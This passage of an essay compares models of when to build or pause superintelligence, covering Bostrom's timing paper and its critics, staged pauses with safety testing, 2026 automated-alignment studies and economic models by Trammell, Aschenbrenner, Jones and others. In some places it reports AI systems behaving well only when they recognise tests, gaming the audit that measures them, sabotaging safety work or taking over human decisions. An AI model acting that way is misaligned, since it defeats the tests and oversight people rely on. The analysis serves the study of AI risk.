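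Kulveit and Häggström both criticise the paper for inviting a motte-and-bailey, a tactic in which someone benefits from a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that certain formulas favour speed if only existing people's life-years count. Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper this way. The paper does state that its analysis, on its own, supports no particular policy.

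### Leaving out future people

Oliver Habryka raised a more fundamental objection in the same discussion. He compared choosing a launch date with no regard for later generations to asking what someone should do if they want to avoid death and don't mind killing others, an attitude he called "deeply sociopathic". He also argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything on slim chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had.

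Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view is not his overall position. He said it might be one part of a more plausible view, or one voting bloc in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly of rival moral theories, and that philosophers normally work out what each component implies. He added that governments act more for their present citizens than impartially for everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on current benefits than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and they leave large debts to their successors.

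Habryka agreed that governments give future people less weight than present ones, but said this is very different from indifference to extinction. Another participant doubted that concern for the far future is strong, citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly. The survey is evidence against the idea that most people are longtermists, but it does not show that they give later generations no weight, which is what the models assume.

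Giving even a small weight to future generations can lengthen the wait by years. The commenter who recoded the model asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years, and life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008. With a 50% initial risk, the same sacrifice lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to nearly 20 and cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. Every delay in Bostrom's basic table grows by at least four years.

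Life expectancy changes slowly around the optimal date, while extinction risk keeps falling quickly. A modest concern for posterity can therefore justify a much longer wait, provided that safety improves during the delay. This is probably the most useful result in the discussion, since it does not require anyone to accept the impersonal view.

### Killing most people to extend the lives of a few

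The same commenter found a troubling implication in one of Bostrom's footnotes. In the footnote, the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the survivors 1,400-year lives. Most people would find the second plan horrifying, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has reason to think the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who could have children and rebuild.

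Bostrom replied that the two-option comparison shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that the later models add other considerations, including the diminishing value of extra years. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery in which most people die and the rest live for centuries also produces extreme inequality, which some people object to even when everyone had the same chance.

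The commenter answered that the argument works at lower risks too. For example, with a 50% initial risk and 5% yearly progress, the best choice in the basic model is to launch while the risk is still 32%. That seems right. Bostrom's distinctions give reasons to think the certain plan is worse than it looks in the model, but they don't make the gamble better. The gamble is worse than its life-expectancy figure suggests because there is a chance that nobody survives, and the person-affecting models count that loss only as the deaths of those now alive.

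Like Binder, Bostrom leaves out failures that might be worse than death. The commenter cousin_it described one possibility, in which powerful people align the AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad as success is good, the break-even risk in the 50% case would halve to about 9%, and the wait would be 16 years.

### Other ways to live longer

The case for building superintelligence soon weakens if people can live longer without it. The commenter quetzal_rainbow argued that the reasoning in Bostrom's paper works even better for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. A failed attempt at cryonics leaves the rest of the world alive. Another commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is, even though he accepts that one would greatly change the best date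 for building superintelligence.

Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would favour a later launch. He thought there was a decent chance that current preservation methods already work, but noted that almost nobody uses them, and he thought medical progress on ageing had been slow so far. Under the formula, halving the yearly death rate to 1.25% would lengthen the wait in the 50% case from 9.4 years to about 15.

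People could change their plans before the treatments arrive. Bostrom writes that if they became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most of them could expect to live that long.

### Could the launch recede forever?

The last objection, from the commenter who raised the footnote, is that a planner who keeps repeating the calculation might never launch. Suppose the model recommends a three-year delay. A year later the population again has an average of 40 years left, because the young have replaced some of the old, so the model might recommend another three years.

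In the basic model, recalculating later doesn't postpone the launch, because the transition risk has fallen in the meantime. A planner who begins with a 9.4-year wait will, a year later, calculate a wait of 8.4 years, and will launch when the risk has fallen to 18.6%, whoever is alive by then. Discounting at a constant rate doesn't change this.

The objection is stronger when extra years have diminishing value. That version of the model counts life-years from the date of the calculation and values the first few most. A planner who starts at a 50% risk intends to launch 8.4 years later, when the risk has fallen to 20.6%. But a planner who starts at a 20% risk waits 1.1 years, so recalculating on the planned date postpones the launch. With a 20% risk and progress of 0.1% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's table is 3.1 days. Recalculating three days later would give almost exactly the same wait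 again. A planner can avoid the problem by continuing to count life-years from the original date.

Bostrom sees two other ways delay could become permanent. People often discount the immediate future much more steeply than the distant future, so they may plan to launch and then keep putting it off. The people who control the launch might also never be very old or very sick, so each new group would have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about it under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over the date.

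## Is a pause worth more before or after the dangerous system exists?

Bostrom's basic timing formula assumes that a year of safety work always removes the same share of the remaining risk. He doubts this, because researchers don't yet have the system they need to make safe, so his later models split the wait into two phases. Phase 1 runs from now until AGI, his term for the dangerous system, is ready to deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between then and large-scale deployment.

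Before the dangerous system exists (Phase 1), researchers can study weaker systems and develop theory, but they don't know which algorithms the final system will use. Once it exists, they can probe it under controlled conditions, adjust it directly and use it for safety research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point, with rapid progress that slows as researchers run out of easy problems.

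### One schedule in full

The paper considers eight schedules, which differ in the length of Phase 1 and the speed of the slower stages. The table shows one of them at three levels of initial risk. The planner discounts future years by 3%, expects life after a successful launch to be twice as good, and values extra years less as a life gets longer. The break-even column comes from applying Bostrom's formulas to each stage of the pause.

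| Stage | Length | Risk removed per year | Break-even risk | Left from 20% | Left from 50% | Left from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 5 years | 5% | – | 15.5% | 38.7% | 73.5% |
| Phase 2, first burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 2.5% | 10.8% | 27.0% | 51.2% |
| Phase 2, fast | 1 year | 25% | 9% | 8.1% | 20.2% | 38.4% |
| Phase 2, slow | 5 years | 5% | 30–32% | 6.3% | 15.6% | 29.7% |
| Phase 2, very slow | No limit | 2% | 46% | – | – | – |

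The risk falls by 48% in the first 1.3 years with the real system. At the Phase 1 pace, the same reduction would take almost 13 years. If these rates are even roughly right, a year of pausing is worth far more just after the system exists than before.

The break-even risk rises from stage to stage because slower progress makes another year of waiting less useful. With an initial risk of 20%, the planner pauses for 9.4 months and launches during the fast year, when the risk has dropped to about 9%. Starting from 50%, the pause lasts 1.3 years and leaves a 20% risk, which would be worth reducing further if fast progress continued, but not at 5% a year. Starting from 95%, the planner keeps waiting into the slow stage and launches after 5.0 years, with the risk still at about 32%.

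Across all eight schedules, many of the recommended pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, because those are the points when one stage ends and the next begins. Real progress would probably slow more gradually, so the exact lengths mean little. The length of the pause also depends on how much work people did beforehand. For a 50% initial risk, it ranges from 3.6 months after 20 years of fairly quick Phase 1 progress to 4.1 years in a case where the system already exists.

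### Hurry, then pause

So far the planner controls only the pause. Bostrom starts there because technical difficulty and competition largely determine how long Phase 1 takes, whereas company leaders or policymakers might choose to pause. He then lets the planner shorten Phase 1 as well, even to zero.

In the schedule above, the default is to launch after five years with no pause. At 20% initial risk, the best plan is to skip Phase 1, pause for 1.3 years to collect the fast gains, and launch 3.7 years earlier than the default, with a risk of about 10.5%. A planner who has to wait through Phase 1 launches 5.8 years from now with a risk of about 9.4%. Skipping it therefore saves 4.5 years and adds about one percentage point of risk. In the model, about a tenth of the people alive today would die during those 4.5 years. At the world's actual death rate, about 3.5% would die, which is still more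 than the added risk.

Bostrom summarizes the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also gives a political reason not to pause early. If a pause comes before it is useful, people may conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to pause again.

The advice to hurry is less reliable than the advice to pause late. At 50% initial risk, the best plan again skips Phase 1, but this improves the outcome by only about 3.5% on the paper's measure of value. If the planner hurries and the pause then never happens, perhaps because competitors are close behind, the risk at launch is 50% instead of 39%, and the outcome is about 15% worse than it would have been at the normal pace. Of these two plans, hurrying is better only if the pause is at least 78% likely to happen. At 20% initial risk, hurrying is better even without the pause.

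The result also depends on this planner counting ordinary deaths. Binder's goal is instead to maximise the chance that humanity survives. With an interim hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting 4.5 years lowers that chance by less than half a percentage point, so avoiding the wait would not justify an extra percentage point of launch risk. On the same schedule, a planner with Binder's goal would pause for about 20 years. Both planners gain the most safety per year of pausing right after the system appears, but they would end the pause at different times.

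### If the last stretch becomes more dangerous

Phase 2 might be a bad time for a long pause. Bostrom points out that systems close to AGI could spread the ability to make new bioweapons, run vast swarms of autonomous drones, disrupt politics, or raise the stakes between states enough to start a major war. They might also produce medical breakthroughs, but new treatments need clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. He concludes that if death rates change sharply around this time, they will more likely rise than fall.

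To test this, he doubles the yearly death rate during the pause from 2.5% to 5%. He also tries the opposite case, in which medicine immediately cuts the rate to 1 in 1,400, which he otherwise expects only after a successful launch. These are the resulting pauses for the schedule above.

| Death rate during the pause | 20% initial risk | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
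| Stays at 2.5% | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 5.0 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 13.6 years |
| Falls to 0.07%, discounting at 1.5% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 29.4 years |

When waiting becomes deadlier, the planner accepts a riskier launch. During the fast year, the break-even risk rises from about 9% to about 14%, so someone who started at 20% launches as soon as the first burst ends. Bostrom calls the overall effect fairly modest, and it is small given that an extra 2.5% a year means nearly 200 million more deaths annually, about three times the current number from all causes. Smaller increases in danger would hardly change the pause, though even a small chance of extinction would matter to a planner who also cares about future generations.

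Better medicine lengthens the pause less than one might expect, partly because the big safety gains come early and partly because of discounting. With a 3% discount rate, the planner loses about 5.5% of the value of success by waiting a year before the breakthrough, and still loses about 3.1% by waiting a year after it. Halving the discount rate matters most where the initial risk is very high, as in the last column, but it can also lengthen short pauses. At a 5% initial risk, the pause grows from 3.6 months to 1.3 years.

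The case for a short Phase 2 is strongest if the finished system could help against the new threats. It is weaker if people could control those threats in other ways, such as by restricting access to the older models.

### A policy in place of a date

All these results assume that the planner knows how dangerous the system is, but in Bostrom's last model the planner has to find out. The planner starts by treating seven possible levels of risk (1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%) as equally likely. Each time safety work removes another 20% of the remaining risk, researchers test the system. Its chance of failing the test equals its true risk at that moment.

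After each test, the planner updates the probability of each risk level by Bayes' rule. The planner multiplies each level's probability by the chance of seeing that test result at that level, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose the seven levels are the system's possible risks when it first exists. By the first test, each risk has fallen by a fifth, and the average across the seven is 40%.

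| Initial risk | Risk at the test | Probability before | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 14.3% | 23.6% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 4% | 14.3% | 22.9% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 16% | 14.3% | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 40% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 64% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| 95% | 76% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 27.1% |
| 99% | 79.2% | 14.3% | 5.0% | 28.3% |

At the 80% level, for example, the chance of passing is 36%. The chances of passing at all seven levels add up to 4.2, so after a pass the probability of the 80% level is 0.36/4.2, or 8.6%. A pass lowers the planner's average estimate of the risk from 40% to about 24%, and a fail raises it to about 64%.

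The best plan is now a policy, a rule for launching or waiting that depends on the results so far. In the schedule used above, a planner without tests would pause for 1.3 years whatever the system was like. With tests, the average pause is 1.1 years if the initial risk is really 1% and 5.3 years if it is really 95%. Over all seven levels, testing lengthens the average pause to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another schedule it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and lets the risk rise slightly. The planner comes out ahead both times. (The paper describes the seven levels as the risk at the start of Phase 2, but its reported figures fit only if they are the risk at the start of Phase 1.)

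The gains are small, between 0.06% and 3.6% of the value at stake, because these tests are crude and infrequent. They can distinguish a terrible system from a passable one, but not a system with a 10% risk from one with a 20% risk. On this schedule, the first three tests come about 2, 7 and 20 months into the pause, and the fourth after six years. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

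A more serious problem is that the model treats every test as independent evidence. Three passes would bring the average estimate down to about 8.5%. If the second and third tests missed the same problems as the first and so repeated its result, the right estimate would be about 15%. If the system recognised tests and behaved well during them, a pass would provide almost no evidence.

### Does safety work speed up once the system exists?

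Bostrom presents the fast stages as a plausible assumption and gives no data for the 70% and 25%. Research from 2026 gives some idea of whether AI systems can do much of the work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models that already help build their successors can help alignment researchers as much. It is based on the study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. This problem is a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI.

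On a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it reaches its full ability, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five more days, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The article's headline says the results then "vanished in production", which suggests that quick gains may not carry over to a real system.

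*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a later study, comes closer to Phase 2. In it, agents worked on ten known problems, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had proposed fixes, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could try repeatedly while the researchers could not revise their proposals. In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model, and raised its score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%. The released version scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

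Here a weaker AI quickly improved a stronger one that was real but unfinished, much as Bostrom imagines. But the agent was optimising the same audit that measured its success, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training. They also warn that some failures may appear only when an AI works for days at a time. Experiments on such failures would be slow, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

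The main argument on the other side is that researchers can't measure the risk of catastrophe as they would a benchmark score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can't release a dangerous AI to see whether it does harm. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Human judgement is unreliable on such questions, and an AI trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Copies of one model will also tend to make the same mistakes, so a large number of favourable studies may be much weaker evidence than it seems. Later experiments expose errors in most sciences, but here the first sign of an error could be a catastrophe. These errors can occur even if the AI doesn't sabotage the work.

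If they are right, the estimated risk could fall much faster than the true risk. Take the schedule above with a 50% initial risk, and suppose that safety work in Phase 2 really continues at only 5% a year. A planner who believes in the windfall launches after a 1.3-year pause, thinking the risk is 20% when it is about 36%.

A planner who knew there was no windfall would have no reason to rush through Phase 1 at 50% initial risk. They would pause for about four years, so the best launch date would be four years later than the default instead of 3.7 years earlier. At 20% initial risk, they would launch at once instead of pausing, because progress without the windfall would be too slow to justify waiting.

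Agents also seem to need more human help on some parts of the work than on others. Chen and colleagues found that starting agents from a researcher's idea made no difference to their results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas, and that current agents are not good enough at finding hacks, which are shortcuts that let an AI score highly without doing the intended task. These findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues' agents were improving scores on benchmarks that people had already chosen, while *Aligning Autoresearch* involved creating new benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about the work of deciding what to measure, and the evidence for a speed-up is weakest there.

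Faster safety research might not be enough if research into more capable AI speeds up too. Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues in *AI safety tax dynamics* that AI may automate capabilities research first because progress there is easier to measure. He expects the need for safety work to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as clever as people would find it hard to seize power, and by the time AI is far beyond that, much of the theory of how to align it should exist. This partly supports a late pause, because it suggests there will be a period when researchers can study powerful systems fairly safely. But Bostrom's model assumes that the system stays fixed during the pause. If developers kept making it more capable and this raised the risk by a third each year, the increase would cancel all the progress of the 25% stage.

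A late speed-up seems likely for faults that people can already describe and measure. It is much less certain for judging whether a superhuman system is safe to release, which the 70% and 25% figures have to include. Some of the missing work can start now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can check easily but non-experts can't, to see whether the methods help non-experts reach the right answer. If the fast stages depend on such preparation for their speed, skipping Phase 1 would slow them down, an effect that the model leaves out. At 50% initial risk, slowing the first 1.3 years of Phase 2 by about 15% would be enough to cancel the benefit of hurrying.

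## What do economic models of growth and extinction risk add?

Bostrom's two-phase models make safety depend partly on how far the technology has come, because research speeds up once the dangerous system exists. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner apply a similar idea to technology as a whole. In their simplest model, the yearly hazard depends only on the world's level of technology, so waiting at a dangerous level does not reduce the hazard. In a December 2025 rewrite of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises existential risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

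### Time spent at each level of technology

Binder's model adds up hazard year by year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add it up level by level instead. Let h(A) be the yearly hazard at technology level A, and let s(A) be the speed of progress there, in levels per year. The world spends 1/s(A) years at each level, so the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ h(A)/s(A) dA.

The total risk on the way to a safe future is the sum of the yearly risk at each level of technology, multiplied by the number of years the world spends at that level. Faster progress reduces the time spent at each level and changes nothing else.

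For example, suppose the world spends 20 years at its present stage, where the hazard is 0.2% a year, and then 30 years at a more dangerous stage, where the hazard is 1% a year. After that, technology makes the world permanently safe. The cumulative hazard is 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34, which gives a 29% chance of catastrophe. If progress were twice as fast, the stages would last 10 and 15 years, the cumulative hazard would be 0.17, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 16%.

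People living through the faster path might well think it was a mistake. In the first 20 years, they would face an 11% risk of catastrophe instead of 4%, because the dangerous stage would start ten years sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that acceleration can raise risk in the short run and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

The argument works only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed, and hurrying changes only when it happens. Stopping has the same problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnology again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in disaster.

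Whether stopping is worse than normal progress depends on how far ahead the planner looks. If the world in the example stayed at its present stage forever, it would last 500 years on average, and its risk over the next century would be 18%, compared with 29% on the normal path. A planner who cares only about the next hundred years should therefore prefer stopping, but one who cares about the very long run should not.

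### When each advance carries its own risk

So far the example has included only state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also add a transition risk to each advance. If that risk is fixed for each advance, the total transition risk doesn't depend on speed, because the world makes the same advances either way. Only a permanent stop reduces this risk, by avoiding the later advances.

Rushing might also make each advance more dangerous, for instance by leaving less time for tests. The yearly hazard then rises more than proportionally with speed. Suppose that the advances in the example add a hazard of 0.10 at normal speed, and that this amount grows in proportion to speed. At m times the normal speed,

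H = 0.34/m + 0.10m,

which is lowest at m = √(0.34/0.10), or about 1.84.

| Speed | Hazard from time spent | Hazard from advances | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of normal | 0.68 | 0.05 | 52% |
| Normal | 0.34 | 0.10 | 36% |
| 1.84 times normal | 0.18 | 0.18 | 31% |
| Four times normal | 0.085 | 0.40 | 38% |

The safest speed in a model like this is always positive and finite, and it can be slower than today's. If the advances added 0.50 at normal speed instead of 0.10, the safest speed would be 0.82 times normal.

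The paper explains that the growth rate that minimises risk can be finite, in which case slowing growth from above that rate makes the world safer. Some readers have missed this. In 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article for business executives, Web Smith takes the paper to show that caution belongs in steering and not in braking, although one of the passages Smith quotes explains that the rate can be finite. The paper does show that a complete and permanent stop cannot be treated as safe when dangerous technology already exists.

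Gan and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) use the same accounting for AI capability alone.

### Richer societies buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second argument is that existential risk might rise and then fall as society gets richer. Pollution often follows this pattern, which economists call an environmental Kuznets curve, because it grows as a country industrialises and falls once people are rich enough to pay for clean air. People in a poor society gain a lot from extra consumption, so they accept dangerous technologies. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they spend more on staying alive. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), faster growth therefore brings larger yearly risks at first, but it can mean fewer dangerous years before society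 is rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

The argument depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent with a curvature parameter, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and every doubling halves the remaining distance to it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1, because otherwise extra consumption loses its value too slowly. If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard keeps falling, but too slowly for the cumulative hazard to stay finite.

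The 2024 version of the paper includes a simulation with γ at 1.5 and economic growth of 2% a year. In this simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 years and then starts to fall. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 65%, and a sudden jump that put technology ten years ahead would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

That is a small gain for such a large jump. Under the formulas, the hazard also declines very slowly after its peak, eventually by about 0.4% a year, and at that rate it would take more than 170 years to halve. Over nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative hazard comes after the peak. Getting over the peak sooner therefore helps much less than "time of perils", the paper's term for the present period, might suggest.

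The curve also depends on the assumption that a society could always lower its hazard by holding consumption fixed and spending all further growth on safety. If that is false, no growth path leads to lasting safety. According to a forum summary of *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticized an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner, for tying risk to consumption when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The newer model ties risk to technology, which answers the criticism as stated, but it still assumes that safety spending can keep up.

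Wealth might not make governments cautious either. One commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of the research, pointed out that fear of conquest can lead states to fund dangerous technology however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubted that speeding up would work if AGI made the peak very high. In the basic model, a higher peak strengthens the case for speed because each year near it is more dangerous. The objection holds if the danger comes from the advance itself, or if the peak would fall with time. The same commenter suggested flattening the curve by spending a larger share of resources on safety. In the two-stage example, halving the hazard of the dangerous stage would lower the total by 0.15,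 almost as much as the 0.17 from doubling the speed of all technological progress.

### How long should AI run?

The economist Charles Jones assumes the opposite, that the world is safe without advanced AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, society can run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Society switches the AI off after T years, and if people have survived, they keep their higher consumption forever. For simplicity, Jones makes all the growth and risk arrive at once, so T really measures how intensively society uses the AI.

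Another year of running the AI is worthwhile as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. If g is the growth rate and h is the yearly extinction risk, society should stop when

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = g/h.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person, so the left-hand ratio starts at about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right-hand ratio is 10. Society therefore runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption. How much richer they must become depends on γ.

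| Curvature (γ) | Running time | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead, g/h is only 5. A year of life is worth more than that for any of these values of γ, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones describes both risk figures as completely made up. The table is still useful because it shows that changing γ alone can move the acceptable risk from 2% to 33%.

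Rich and poor people should also disagree about how much risk to accept. At a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own consumption, and would run the AI at any risk below 4% a year. For someone who consumes twice the average, the limit is about 0.8%. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about people in poor countries, but based it on their shorter remaining lives.

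### Longer lives count for more than wealth

In Jones's second model, society chooses once between adopting AI permanently, with a one-time extinction risk, and never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. The model gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and 200-year lives |
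|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When there is a ceiling on the wellbeing that wealth can bring, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk. Longer life isn't limited in this way, because a second century of life adds as much wellbeing per year as the first. Jones says longer lives are in the same units as extinction risk. At a curvature of 2, longer lives alone, with growth left at 2%, would justify a risk of about 26%, so the economic boom accounts for very little of the 29%.

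Bostrom's life-expectancy models can favor launching despite high risk, while many economic models do not, partly because his models assume that a successful launch brings 1,400-year lives, and the simplest version gives every extra year full value. If success brought wealth but no medical breakthrough, most of the case for a dangerous launch would disappear.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI extends lives. With a curvature of 2 and infinite consumption as the payoff, a more patient planner lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI doubles them. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives make the population grow permanently faster, and a patient planner values the extra people. Jones shows that the result doesn't depend entirely on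 faster population growth. If the same number of people were born every year, doubling their lifespans would double the population, and a planner who simply added up everyone's wellbeing would accept a risk of up to 50%.

The 91% figure also depends on there being only one chance to adopt AI. A patient planner loses little by waiting a few decades, so if safety work could reduce the risk in that time, the same patience would be a reason to wait. Jones acknowledges this omission and suggests that such calculations apply once the risk cannot be reduced further.

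### Pausing, and paying, for safety

Tom Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding two features that Jones left out. In Houlden's model, the economy grows by 2% a year even without AI, and a pause before deployment lowers AI's yearly risk.

Growth without AI makes the planner more cautious, because switching AI off no longer means giving up all progress. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37 if the curvature is near 1. If the curvature is 2, the planner no longer runs it at all.

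To study pauses, Houlden raises growth under AI to 30% a year and assumes that the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by 10% or 20% for each year of pausing. For nearly logarithmic utility, the post reports pauses of 5 and 13 years, which cut the yearly risk to 0.6% and 0.27%. For utility functions with more curvature, it originally reported no worthwhile pause. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction saying that the code had settled on local optima and that a new version finds worthwhile pauses missing from the original table.

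Solving the model directly with a curvature of 2, a discount rate of 2% and safety progress of 10% a year shows that the best plan is to pause for about 14 years and then run the AI for about six, at a total extinction risk of about 1.5%. Without a pause, the planner would run it for only 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2.4%. The pause nearly doubles what AI adds to the value of the future. Pausing makes sense here because people whose wellbeing is close to its ceiling gain little from getting richer sooner.

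Houlden points out that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless someone invests in safety during it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how large that investment should be. In this model, society can spend money on safety but can't delay AI, which arrives on a fixed date.

Jones starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. The baseline assumes a 1% extinction risk ten years from now. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for the decade, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

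That spending would lower the risk only from 1% to about 0.67%, but it is still worthwhile because the lives of everyone now alive are worth so much. If the initial risk is half as large, the best share falls to 8.3% of GDP. If the risk is below about 0.24%, the best share is zero, because even the first dollar reduces the risk too little to justify spending it. Across a wide range of randomly drawn assumptions, the best share averages above 8%.

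The model's weak point is its assumption about how effective the spending would be. Jones picks a range but has no data to narrow it, and even 1% of GDP would be an enormous amount for a field that might not have enough trained people to use it. The result is still a useful correction to the timing models, because if money can speed up safety progress, a planner who only chooses a date has left out one of the main decisions.

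### When not building is best

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) study transformative AI, defined as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They expect such a system to take over most important decisions, partly because companies and states that kept slower humans in charge would lose to competitors. In their view, people could not reverse the takeover, so humanity's future would depend on whether the system's goals are compatible with human flourishing.

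In the good scenario, a fully automated economy grows about as fast as the stock of computers and robots. In the bad scenarios, humanity goes extinct, either immediately or later. Delayed extinction matters for models with a single launch date because a misaligned system might do no harm until it gained some new capability, so surviving the launch would not show that the danger had passed.

Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a lot to reduce extinction risk. If the risk can't be brought to zero, the planner would often prefer never to build transformative AI. This conclusion changes only if utility is unbounded, because the wealth in the good scenario can then outweigh losing everything in the bad ones.

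This fits Jones's numbers. At a curvature of 2, growth alone justifies a risk of at most 4.9%, so if safety research could never get the risk below, say, 8%, it would be best not to build superintelligence. In Binder's model, by contrast, a planner facing an 8% risk that will never fall should launch at once, because the model gives no value to a world without superintelligence. In Jones's model, people in that world go on living well and getting richer.

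### Why these papers disagree

Part of the disagreement is about whether the world is safe without advanced AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise earlier work for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe, and that assumption has a large effect on Jones's results. In the second model, with a curvature of 2, 10% growth and no gain in lifespan, the highest acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 9.6% if the world without AI faces an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year that AI would remove.

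The effect is much larger for a patient planner. Jones's planner discounts the future, including ordinary deaths, at 2% a year. At 0.5%, the highest acceptable risk is about 2% if the world is otherwise safe and 19% if it isn't. A planner who cares about the distant future puts little value on a boom but a lot on removing a hazard that would otherwise continue for centuries. The size of the background hazard, and how much of it AI would remove, therefore matter most to this kind of planner.

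The value of extra consumption explains most of the remaining difference between Jones's results, and between Growiec and Prettner's main finding and its exception. Jones finds it unappealing that, with low curvature, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, and notes that much of the economics literature uses values of γ above 1. These seem good reasons to prefer the cautious figures, although economists estimate γ from ordinary choices about income and risk, and nobody has observed how people value a 55-fold increase in consumption. Houlden also cites Trammell's worry that new products may keep raising the ceiling on wellbeing, since even an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not buy modern medicine.

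| Model | World without further progress | Source of safety | What the planner values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Constant hazard | Time | Chance of a good future |
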